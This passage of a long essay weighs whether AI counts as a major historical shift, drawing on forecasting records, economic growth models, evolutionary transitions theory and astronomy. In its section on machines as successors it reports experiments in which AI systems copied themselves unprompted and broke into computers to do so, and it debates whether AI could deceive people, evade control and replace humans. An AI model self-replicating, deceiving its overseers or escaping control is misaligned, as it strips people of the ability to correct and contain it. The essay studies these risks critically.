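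The wording of one survey question also caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning among other things that AI would do years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would *choose* "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who is sure progress will be moderate might still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

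The record does not justify moving every forecast about AI earlier. Good and the enthusiasts Platt had in mind were decades too early, and the events they predicted were closer to an intelligence explosion than test scores are. Todd notes that forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026 have been right so far. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in another forecasting exercise got the 2025 test scores about right but underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, seventeen years earlier than the large survey's date for AI that can do every task.

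That is little reason to trust the earlier date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected human-level AI soon did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it much later. People who disagree by decades about human-level AI can agree about next year's test scores, so a good record of predicting test scores is little guide to who is right about human-level AI.

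## Economic history as a measure of a major shift

The rise of farming and the rise of industry are the obvious standards for a major shift in human history. Economists compare them using gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It measures pace, the first of the three tests for Price's claim. Its record goes back much further than any forecaster's, although most of it is guesswork.

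### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) described history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson's data are reconstructions. DeLong (1998) had combined estimates of world population with estimates of income per person. The income figures from 1820 onwards came from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and DeLong inferred the earlier ones from population growth. Hanson kept most of this series but replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, which suggest that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that best fitted the resulting 54 data points, which span two million years.

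| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A further mode, if the pattern held | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The last row follows from division, since 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Hanson thought the world would probably see a new mode within a century if the pattern held, and he mentioned computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

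Hanson's equation gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for the economy once the industrial mode has fully taken over, but the economy has never doubled that fast. When he wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the difference as a slow transition that was still under way. His equation implies that the doubling time should have fallen to 12 or 13 years by 2020, but the economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to figures in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

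Using the 15-year doubling time that Hanson observed, industry grew only about 61 times faster than farming. Another speedup of 61 to 246 times would then shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson also tried a simpler equation that adds four exponential curves, and its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years.

### What two jumps can predict

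Even with perfect data, there would be only two past jumps to learn from. If the sizes of such jumps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a third value from two gives, with 90% confidence, a speed-up of between 10 and 3,500 times. The economy would then double in anything from seven months to sixteen hours. The range of nine to sixteen days looks precise only because the two past jumps happen to be close in size.

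That calculation also assumes there will be a third jump. Hanson tried to estimate when it would come by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth. His preferred version of the estimate gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. Counting growth differently gave 2067 or 2075. The abstract of another version of the paper is about right in saying that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

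Very fast growth would also meet physical obstacles. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, so an economy that doubled every nine days could not consist mainly of new buildings.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Hanson's curves describe growth without explaining it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Kremer proposed an explanation that resembles Good's loop, with people in place of machines. More people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas.

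In the simplest version of his model, output depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A p^α

The exponent α is below 1, because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level near subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer ones. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate of gp, where g is the research productivity of one person. Putting these assumptions together gives:

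growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)

When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is singular growth.

The data fit roughly. In Kremer's table, about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. In 1960 there were 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. The population was about 750 times as large, and its growth rate was about 450 times as high.

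Kremer's second test does not depend on guesses about ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had hunter-gatherers, with about 0.03 people per square kilometre. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24.

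The result is striking for such a simple model, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had more large animals that people could tame.

### Roodman's curve to infinity

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a more general version of the same idea to world output since 10,000 BC. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the growth rate as proportional to output raised to a power B. His best estimate of B was 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by 46%. This corresponds to an exponent r of 1.55 in the equation used earlier for machines that improve machines, so output in the model reaches infinity in a finite time.

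Roodman added random shocks to the equation, partly in the hope that infinite output would be possible but not certain. It remained all but certain in the model, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that output could rise or collapse dramatically. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in one simulation exploded and then crashed.

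He also reported where the model fails. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it assigned a 95% chance to world output in 1820 being lower than it was. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, given what came before, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. The smooth curve therefore misses both the Industrial Revolution, the one acceleration for which there is good evidence, and the steadier growth of recent decades.

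Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted, half in jest, that the world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by about half.

### Garfinkel's case against the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel checked the sources behind these figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, and found almost no evidence that growth had been speeding up steadily before the Industrial Revolution. He thought a single transition around that time fit the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration.

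An error in a single population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averaged 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, which suggests that it accelerated. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed.

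One reader replied that bad data are no reason to prefer separate jumps. Three curves have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong, yet they fit the period since 1500 badly. But the reader agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may well be too poor to use.

Garfinkel is right that the ancient data cannot settle the matter, and this weakens Hanson's forecast as much as Roodman's, because the doubling times for foragers and farmers come from similar estimates. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* makes a less exact but much better supported claim, that the modern phase is undisputedly much shorter than the earlier ones and has had much faster growth. The pace of growth has changed enormously at least once, so it could change that much again, but the record does not show when or by how much.

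### Machines in place of extra people

Steady growth in the richest countries is puzzling if ideas lead to more ideas. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The usual explanation is that people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Kremer's fuller model allows for such a decline.

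Tom Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same models can explain both the steady growth since 1880 and a later explosion. If ideas become harder to find, constant growth requires a steadily growing population. But if extra output again produced extra researchers, growth could accelerate. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he argued that AI could have this effect, because an economy can produce machines that replace workers.

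Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Four times the output allows four times the investment, so in the next generation each input rises by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling all the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. The economy therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

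In rich countries labour is no longer part of this loop, because parents do not respond to higher incomes by having more children. Machines that could do the work of people, including research, would make labour part of it again. They would also shorten the loop, because adding a worker would no longer mean raising a child for twenty years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on "knife edge conditions". Growth eventually settles down if doubling everything an economy can accumulate slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates towards infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. This is fair criticism of anyone who treats the infinity as a forecast. But steady growth also depends on an assumption, because the models Roodman studied produce it only if the economist fixes the growth rate of some input in advance.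 And an economy just below the edge could grow very fast for decades before settling down.

### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more modest claim than infinite output: AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs about a tenth as much computing power as it did the year before and the available computing power rises 2.5 times. Once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than ever before.

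The paper calculates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. Even if the shortage of laboratories and the time that experiments take raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, that growth would exceed it by a factor of about 1,000.

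But the calculation leaves a margin only in the amount of thinking, and other things are more likely to hold progress back. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many researchers study the results. The paper replies that progress is an average across all fields, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. That is true, but it weakens the claim. If a tenth of all fields advanced a hundred times faster and the rest kept their current pace, the average speed would be almost eleven times today's. That would count as a century of progress in a decade, even though nine fields out of ten had gained only ten years. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly while medicine and housing improved no faster than they do now.

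A century of growth at 1.7% a year multiplies income per person by 5.4. Matching that increase in a decade would require growth of about 18% a year. This would be much slower than Hanson's next growth mode, but no large economy has ever grown so fast for so long. If growth at that rate continued for several decades, it could reasonably rank with the Industrial Revolution.

### How fast people and organisations change

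Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They think the obstacles can change too. In medicine, they ask whether regulators could test drugs faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulations.

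Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute drew on the history of electricity. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after rearranging whole factories around production lines. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread decades after its invention.

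Hanson's results give them some support. In his model, farming replaced foraging quite abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over slowly because it and the older economy helped each other. If AI mostly helps existing firms, it should also spread slowly. If AI systems can run new firms by themselves, those firms would not have to wait for the old ones to reorganise, though they would still need customers, permits and electricity.

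Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, which the century-in-a-decade claim depends on. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer systems.

So far the growth figures support their view. Roodman's curve, without the random shocks, implies that the world economy should be growing about 9% a year in 2026, but it grew between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2024. AI had still had little effect on output by 2026, as Todd noted, so the productivity gains that AI companies report among their own engineers have not yet visibly changed the wider economy.

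However, ordinary growth today is weak evidence about the 2030s. A part of the economy that doubles every year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth when it makes up 0.1% of output, which is too little to notice. About seven years later, it makes up a tenth of output and adds ten points. Total growth would look normal for most of that time, so a better indicator is whether the AI-run part of the economy keeps doubling, and how quickly.

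### What output leaves out

Output can jump without making anyone better off. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and Roodman notes that living standards may even have fallen over the long run. Farming is one of the two great accelerations in Hanson's series, but for thousands of years it mainly increased the number of poor people. In modern times, the series instead understates how much better off people have become. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* explains that the version of DeLong's data it uses leaves out the benefit of new kinds of goods, so antibiotics count for no more than what people pay for them.

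Output also doesn't measure how income is distributed. If machines raised world output tenfold but their owners kept 95% of it, everyone else would share half of what the world produces now. Roodman adds that a future measure might count the welfare of artificial minds, in which case output could soar without any change in human lives.

Output also doesn't measure who makes the decisions. A company would report the same sales whether people or machines chose what it made, but the difference matters a great deal to Price's question of who controls the environment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, and that people might have to make important decisions too quickly. If the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations,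 believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

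## The history of life and the universe as a measure of a major shift

World output measures the pace of change, but a major shift in Price's sense would also change what carries intelligence or how far its effects extend. Biologists have identified a few occasions when the carriers of life's information changed, and astronomers can calculate how far a change on Earth could spread.

### How single cells became animals

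Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to grow more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. They suggested that the lineages that did grow more complex went through a few major transitions, which changed how living things store and pass on information. Their list had eight, from the first self-copying molecules enclosed in compartments to human societies with language. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, shortened it to seven. For example, he no longer counts sex as a separate transition, but he adds the capture of the microbes that became the light-harvesting parts of plant cells.

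Three features recur in these transitions:

1. Things that once reproduced independently can now reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.
2. The parts divide the work among themselves, which makes the whole more efficient.
3. New ways of storing and passing on information appear.

Szathmáry adds that a transition need not have every feature, and that the features need not be equally important. This makes it easy to add new cases to the list, so it helps to check which features a proposed case lacks.

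The origin of animals has all three. A single-celled organism reproduces by dividing, and the two new cells usually separate. In Szathmáry's account, the change began when the cells stayed together and the clump benefited from its size, perhaps because it was harder to swallow. Later the clump began to control when each cell divided, and cells took on different jobs. Most animal embryos now set aside a few cells early, the germ line, to produce eggs or sperm. A skin cell can still divide, but all its descendants die with the body.

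The new form of inheritance works inside the body. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes, but chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes each cell uses. When a liver cell divides, it passes on the marks as well as the genes, so the new cells are also liver cells.

Cooperation between cells can break down, as when a cancer multiplies at the body's expense. Close kinship prevents most of this conflict, because an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and a skin cell that helps the germ line also helps spread its own genes. But Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have become infectious and now evolve as separate lineages. Parts of a larger whole can therefore regain their independence, though they rarely do.

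### The same features in AI

AI fits best in how it stores information. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which only a few types can be copied, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types far outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. A neural network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has about 10 to the power of 4.8 trillion possible states. Almost all of these sequences and states are useless, but neither genes nor neural networks will run out of new variations.

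Machines can also pass on what they have learned, whereas genes rarely transmit traits acquired during life, such as a blacksmith's strong arms. A developer can start a new model from the weights of an old one and keep the benefit of its training. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that an AI system could incorporate useful code it finds elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria.

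People have long passed on what they learn, however. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* describes a hypothesis that the main channel of human inheritance has been shifting from genes to culture over the long run of our evolution. If so, AI continues an old transition, except that stored knowledge can now be used without a human reader.

The division of labour is a weaker match. AI agents divide work among themselves and with people, much as office staff do. In the origin of animals, cells became so specialised that they could no longer live alone. Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google researchers who expect an intelligence explosion to resemble a growing city, thinks modern people are approaching the same dependence. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he compares New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian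 people who can walk into the jungle with nothing and return three days later with baskets of food.

He also imagines a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the United States. In 1924 only half of American households had electricity and most critical machinery was mechanical, so the country would have coped. Today water pumps, farms and lorries would stop, and a great many people would die. The example is good evidence of dependence on electronics, but not yet of dependence on AI. If every language model stopped working, many businesses would suffer, but most pumps and tractors would keep running.

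Human specialisation is also easier to undo than that of cells. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, cites the biologist Daniel McShea's point that people differ mostly in behaviour, and that these differences are mostly reversible. Unlike a nerve cell, which cannot take over the work of the liver, an accountant can learn to farm. A company can likewise replace one AI model with another, or go back to having people do the work.

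AI has clearly not brought about the loss of independent reproduction that marks a major evolutionary transition. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that after a completed transition, the former individuals can replicate only as part of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. People still have children without AI's help, and no combination of a person and a machine produces another such combination. AI systems have not lost an independent existence either, because they never had one.

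| Feature | Origin of animals | Human language | AI at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| New way to store and pass on information | Marks that control which genes a cell uses | Speech, and later writing | Network weights that people can copy exactly |
| Division of labour | Permanent, with many types of cell | Trades and professions, mostly reversible | People and AI agents share work, mostly reversibly |
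| Loss of independent reproduction | Almost complete | None | None |

Language is therefore an easier standard for AI to meet than the origin of animals. Szathmáry lists it as a major transition, although people who speak still reproduce individually. Nejad Kourki accepts that human history may contain major transitions in this broad sense, but denies that societies have become individuals. Societies survive or grow, but they seldom produce daughter societies that inherit their traits, and selection needs that kind of reproduction to build anything as intricate as an animal. AI has a reasonable claim to a place on the list if a change in how information travels is enough, but neither AI nor language belongs there if a major transition must create a new kind of individual.

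### Partners in a larger whole

Agüera y Arcas takes the broad view and would add farming, cities and industry to the list. He describes the Industrial Revolution as a symbiosis between people and heat engines, in which engines released energy for society much as mitochondria, the descendants of captured bacteria, do for the cell. In his account, AI adds machines that model the world as brains do, and he expects them to outnumber people soon. He does not see them as alien, because language models distil what people have collectively written. He thinks general intelligence already arrived when developers began training models to predict text instead of to perform one task, and that progress since then has been a matter of degree.

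This account explains why AI could matter enormously without an intelligence explosion, but it uses "symbiosis" loosely. Mitochondria reproduce and are inherited through the egg, whereas steam engines do not reproduce. *Instrumental succession* goes further and calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality", because people's thoughts are the raw material of language models. But people's thoughts are also the raw material of libraries, and we don't usually say that readers have merged with them.

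Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Society, and his colleague Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that people and AI could come to function as one individual that selection acts on as a whole, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). They compare this to the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. AI would store information and coordinate behaviour, while people would supply bodies, energy and reproduction.

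Selection can work on such partnerships only if they differ from each other, reproduce, and pass on their differences. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) suggests a simple way to meet these conditions. Parents would copy the contents of their AI devices to each new child's device. Families would then inherit software along with genes, and combinations that left more descendants would become more common. Rainey considered this "imminently realizable".

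He has since described a version with companies. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and staff training methods in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit people and run a similar firm. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions.

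The family version has a serious timing problem. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, but developers replace their AI models every year or so, so little of the inherited system would remain by the time a child grew up. Updates also reach all customers at once, which would erase the differences between families on which selection depends. The company version is more plausible because firms could reproduce much faster. Fast-food franchises already come close to reproducing, since every new branch works from the same manual, but head office decides where to open branches, and a branch does not found others.

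Rainey warns that people could end up, like mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role", and this warning does not depend on which version is right. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. In a partnership that reproduced as a unit, selection would favour whatever arrangement left the most copies, even if humans had started the partnership.

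### Machines as successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace humans rather than become their partners. In *Mind Children* (1988) he borrowed an idea from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first genes were made of clay. Clay crystals have irregularities that new layers can copy as the crystal grows. In Cairns-Smith's theory, some crystals began making organic molecules that helped them spread. These molecules eventually became better than the clay at storing information and replaced it, a process Cairns-Smith called a genetic takeover.

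Moravec thought that a second takeover had begun. Culture, which people carry in their heads and books, had already taken over much of the role of genes. The takeover would be complete when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without people. Human genes would have made these machines possible but would no longer be needed.

The clay theory has never had much experimental support, so it's a poor precedent. The change from RNA to DNA is a better one. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, probably did the work of both genes and enzymes in early life, and DNA later took over as the main store of genetic information. But every living cell still uses RNA to read its genes. Whole levels of life have usually survived transitions too. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler and more complex organisms come to coexist, and bacteria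 still dominate the Earth by many measures.

Coexistence between levels is only limited comfort, because it does not protect any particular species. Bacteria survived as a group, but countless kinds died out. Early humans helped drive many large mammals to extinction, though mammals in general survived.

Szathmáry now considers it a real possibility that AI will replace humans. With Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, he warns of AI systems that copy themselves with variations and so evolve by natural selection. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, he says that unless we act, we may see a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". The systems could do this without being more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways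 that help it spread.

Imperfect control could make matters worse, because the systems that escaped it would be the ones that left copies, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and his colleagues also doubt that AI will stay tame as farm animals have. Breeding cows for milk had no effect on whether people could control them, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems evade control.

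In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He denies that selection by users with different tastes amounts to natural selection, since thousands of separate farmers also bred medieval crops. He thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose some day, and he supports banning it. But he expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

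In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They also argue that an AI able to deceive people could gain influence over them and use it to spread. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology serves the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone.

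The chess program is a weak example because it can only choose moves. Boudry's reply about deception is stronger, but it would stop being true of any system whose behaviour determined how many copies it left. The self-copying experiments matter for that reason, although they do not show that a takeover is close. A program that copies itself to a stolen server is like a virus, which can multiply only by using a living cell. The program needs chips, power stations and repair crews, and people provide all of these. It could do great damage, but it would not survive if it destroyed the people it depends on. Moravec's takeover requires machines that can run the whole supply chain without people.

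### A tool, for now

The view that AI is one more tool is the simplest account of the present, and Rainey's review of past cases partly supports it. Dams, tools and writing all changed the conditions under which their makers evolved, but none became part of a new individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a review of how cooperation evolved, defines an individual as a discrete thing whose interdependent parts work towards shared reproductive goals with little conflict. A person with a chatbot fits almost none of this definition.

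The Open Forum article concludes that some trends in AI look like the beginnings of a major transition but are not yet evidence of one. AI systems are growing more complex, their developers keep finding new ways for them to process information, and teams of agents make it harder to say what counts as a single AI. The article doesn't treat these trends as evidence because they all happen in ordinary evolution too, on a smaller scale.

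However, a transition in its early stages would look much like ordinary tool use. Rainey warns that people could miss one because they would still think of AI as a product. This warning is not evidence of a transition, since it would apply equally if none were happening. More useful signs would be AI systems that determined which of their own variants were copied, people who could no longer live without a particular system, or machines that built their successors without human labour.

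A different list of milestones makes room for AI without requiring any new individual. In 2000 the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divided the history of life into six "megatrajectories":

1. from the origin of life to the last common ancestor of everything now alive
2. the diversification of bacteria and similar simple cells
3. the diversification of single cells with a nucleus
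4. multicellular life in water
5. life on land
6. intelligence and technology

Each could begin only after the one before it, and each let life use its surroundings in new ways. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury later proposed a seventh, postbiological evolution. It would begin with AI at least as intelligent as humans and similarly powerful technologies, such as machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule or remove matter from stars.

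Whether AI counts as a seventh megatrajectory depends on whether it opens up environments that the sixth could not. Even a very capable chatbot does not do this. Space is the obvious candidate. Robot probes have visited every planet in the solar system, but people built them all on Earth, and none can fully repair itself or make another. If a colony of machines on the Moon could mine, build and grow without supplies from Earth, the case would be much stronger.

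### The postbiological universe

Steven Dick, an astronomer and former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that intelligence in much of the universe may already be nonbiological. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if intelligent species exist elsewhere, some could have had technology for a very long time. Culture also changes much faster than genes. Dick proposed what he called the intelligence principle, that any society able to improve its intelligence will do so, because not doing so would risk its survival. Given enough time, the result would be a "postbiological universe" in which most intelligence is artificial.

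Martin Rees reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He expects the era of organic thought to be brief, falling between the first simple life and a much longer era of machines. If a technological species stays biological for 10,000 years, and its machines then last for a billion, an observer who came across that civilisation at a random moment would find machines 99,999 times out of 100,000. Rees therefore thinks that any signal from another civilisation would probably come from a machine.

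Rees's calculation works only if some machines survive. Suppose that nine in ten technological species destroy themselves and their machines before the machines can run without them. The remaining tenth would still account for nearly all the technological years in the universe, and Rees would still be right about what astronomers are likely to find, but most species like ours would go extinct. His argument is therefore about the universe as a whole and is a poor guide to what will happen on Earth. Dick's intelligence principle is also doubtful, because a society that could improve its intelligence might decide that doing so was too dangerous.

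Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, described four great stages of the universe on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Sutton sees the last step as a change from replication to design. People can make intelligent beings by having children, but they do not understand how their children's minds work. A designer who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and the beings they designed could do the same.

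That is a difference in how intelligence would pass from one generation to the next, so it bears directly on the test of medium. It describes present systems less well, because developers train neural networks and cannot explain most of what the weights do. In this respect a language model resembles a child.

Sutton's stages also differ in scale. The observable universe contains more than 10²² stars, but life is known on only one planet, and designed intelligence has barely started there. Stars are a stage of the universe because they formed nearly everywhere, so designed beings could become a stage only if they spread or have also arisen in many other places.

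### What the speed of light allows

A local event becomes cosmic if its effects reach other stars and last. Radio broadcasts meet the first requirement, since the earliest have travelled about a hundred light-years, but they are now too faint to change anything. Something that used the energy of other stars, or settled around them for millions of years, would meet both requirements.

Intelligence could spread through the galaxy, but only slowly, and it could not think as a single mind on that scale. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a message takes at least 100,000 years to cross it, and a reply takes as long again. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a question and its answer would take more than eight years. To a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, this would feel like more than eight million years. The machines around each star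 would have to make their own decisions, and after thousands of years apart they might have little in common.

The effects of an intelligence explosion could not travel faster than light. If one ran its course on Earth in a year, nobody near another star could know about it for at least another three. The tests of pace and reach therefore give different results. The Earth lies about halfway between the galaxy's centre and its edge, so a change that takes months on Earth would need at least roughly 75,000 years to affect the far edge.

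Over cosmic time, though, the speed of light is only a mild obstacle. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) write that slow ships would take about 100 million years to cross the galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old. That is a speed of 300 kilometres per second, or a thousandth of the speed of light. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, travels at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed it would take 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star and 1.8 billion years to cross the galaxy, less than a fifth of the galaxy's age.

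Machines are much better suited to such journeys than people, since they could switch themselves off on the way. But no machine has ever worked for even a thousand years, and a probe would have to arrive in good enough condition to build a new industry from raw rock. The expansion of space sets a firmer limit beyond the galaxy. It is carrying about 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe away so fast that nothing sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach them. A "cosmic" shift that began on Earth could therefore affect at most a small share of the universe.

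### The missing neighbours

If intelligence often leaves biology and then spreads, this should already have happened elsewhere. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. There has been ample time to cross the galaxy, yet astronomers see no sign that anyone has.

How much we can conclude from this silence depends on what we expected to see. In 2018, Wright, one of the astronomers who worked with Mills, and two colleagues estimated how much of the possible range of radio signals had been searched, taking into account properties such as direction, frequency and strength. They compared the fraction searched to a small swimming pool's share of the water in Earth's oceans. Finding no fish in that much seawater would not show that the oceans were empty, so the lack of radio messages found so far is very weak evidence that there are none.

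Searches for large-scale engineering are more informative. Whatever a civilisation does with starlight, the energy must eventually leave as heat, which can be detected as infrared light. A team that included Wright looked at about 100,000 galaxies with NASA's WISE space telescope and reported in 2015 that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. This is good evidence that civilisations hardly ever use that much of a galaxy's starlight, but little evidence about how often they use 1% of it.

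Ćirković and Bradbury suggested another reason postbiological civilisations would be hard to see. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so machines that cared mainly about computing might move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy and waste as little heat as possible. That is possible, but the explanation works only if almost all of them do this, because a single exception that spread would be conspicuous.

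The economist Robin Hanson proposed that some very unlikely step, which he called the Great Filter, stops dead matter from turning into a civilisation that fills the galaxy. He listed nine steps, of which eight lie in Earth's past and the last is the spread from star to star. Our prospects of spreading may be good if the hard step is behind us, but if it is still to come, something usually stops species like ours. AI that kills its makers is a poor candidate for the filter, because the machines would remain and could still spread. AI that leads to the destruction of both its makers and itself would fit better.

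In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter had given a reason to think the difficulty lies in the past. Humans appeared about five billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually arose quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, and that we are a rare case in which it arose in time.

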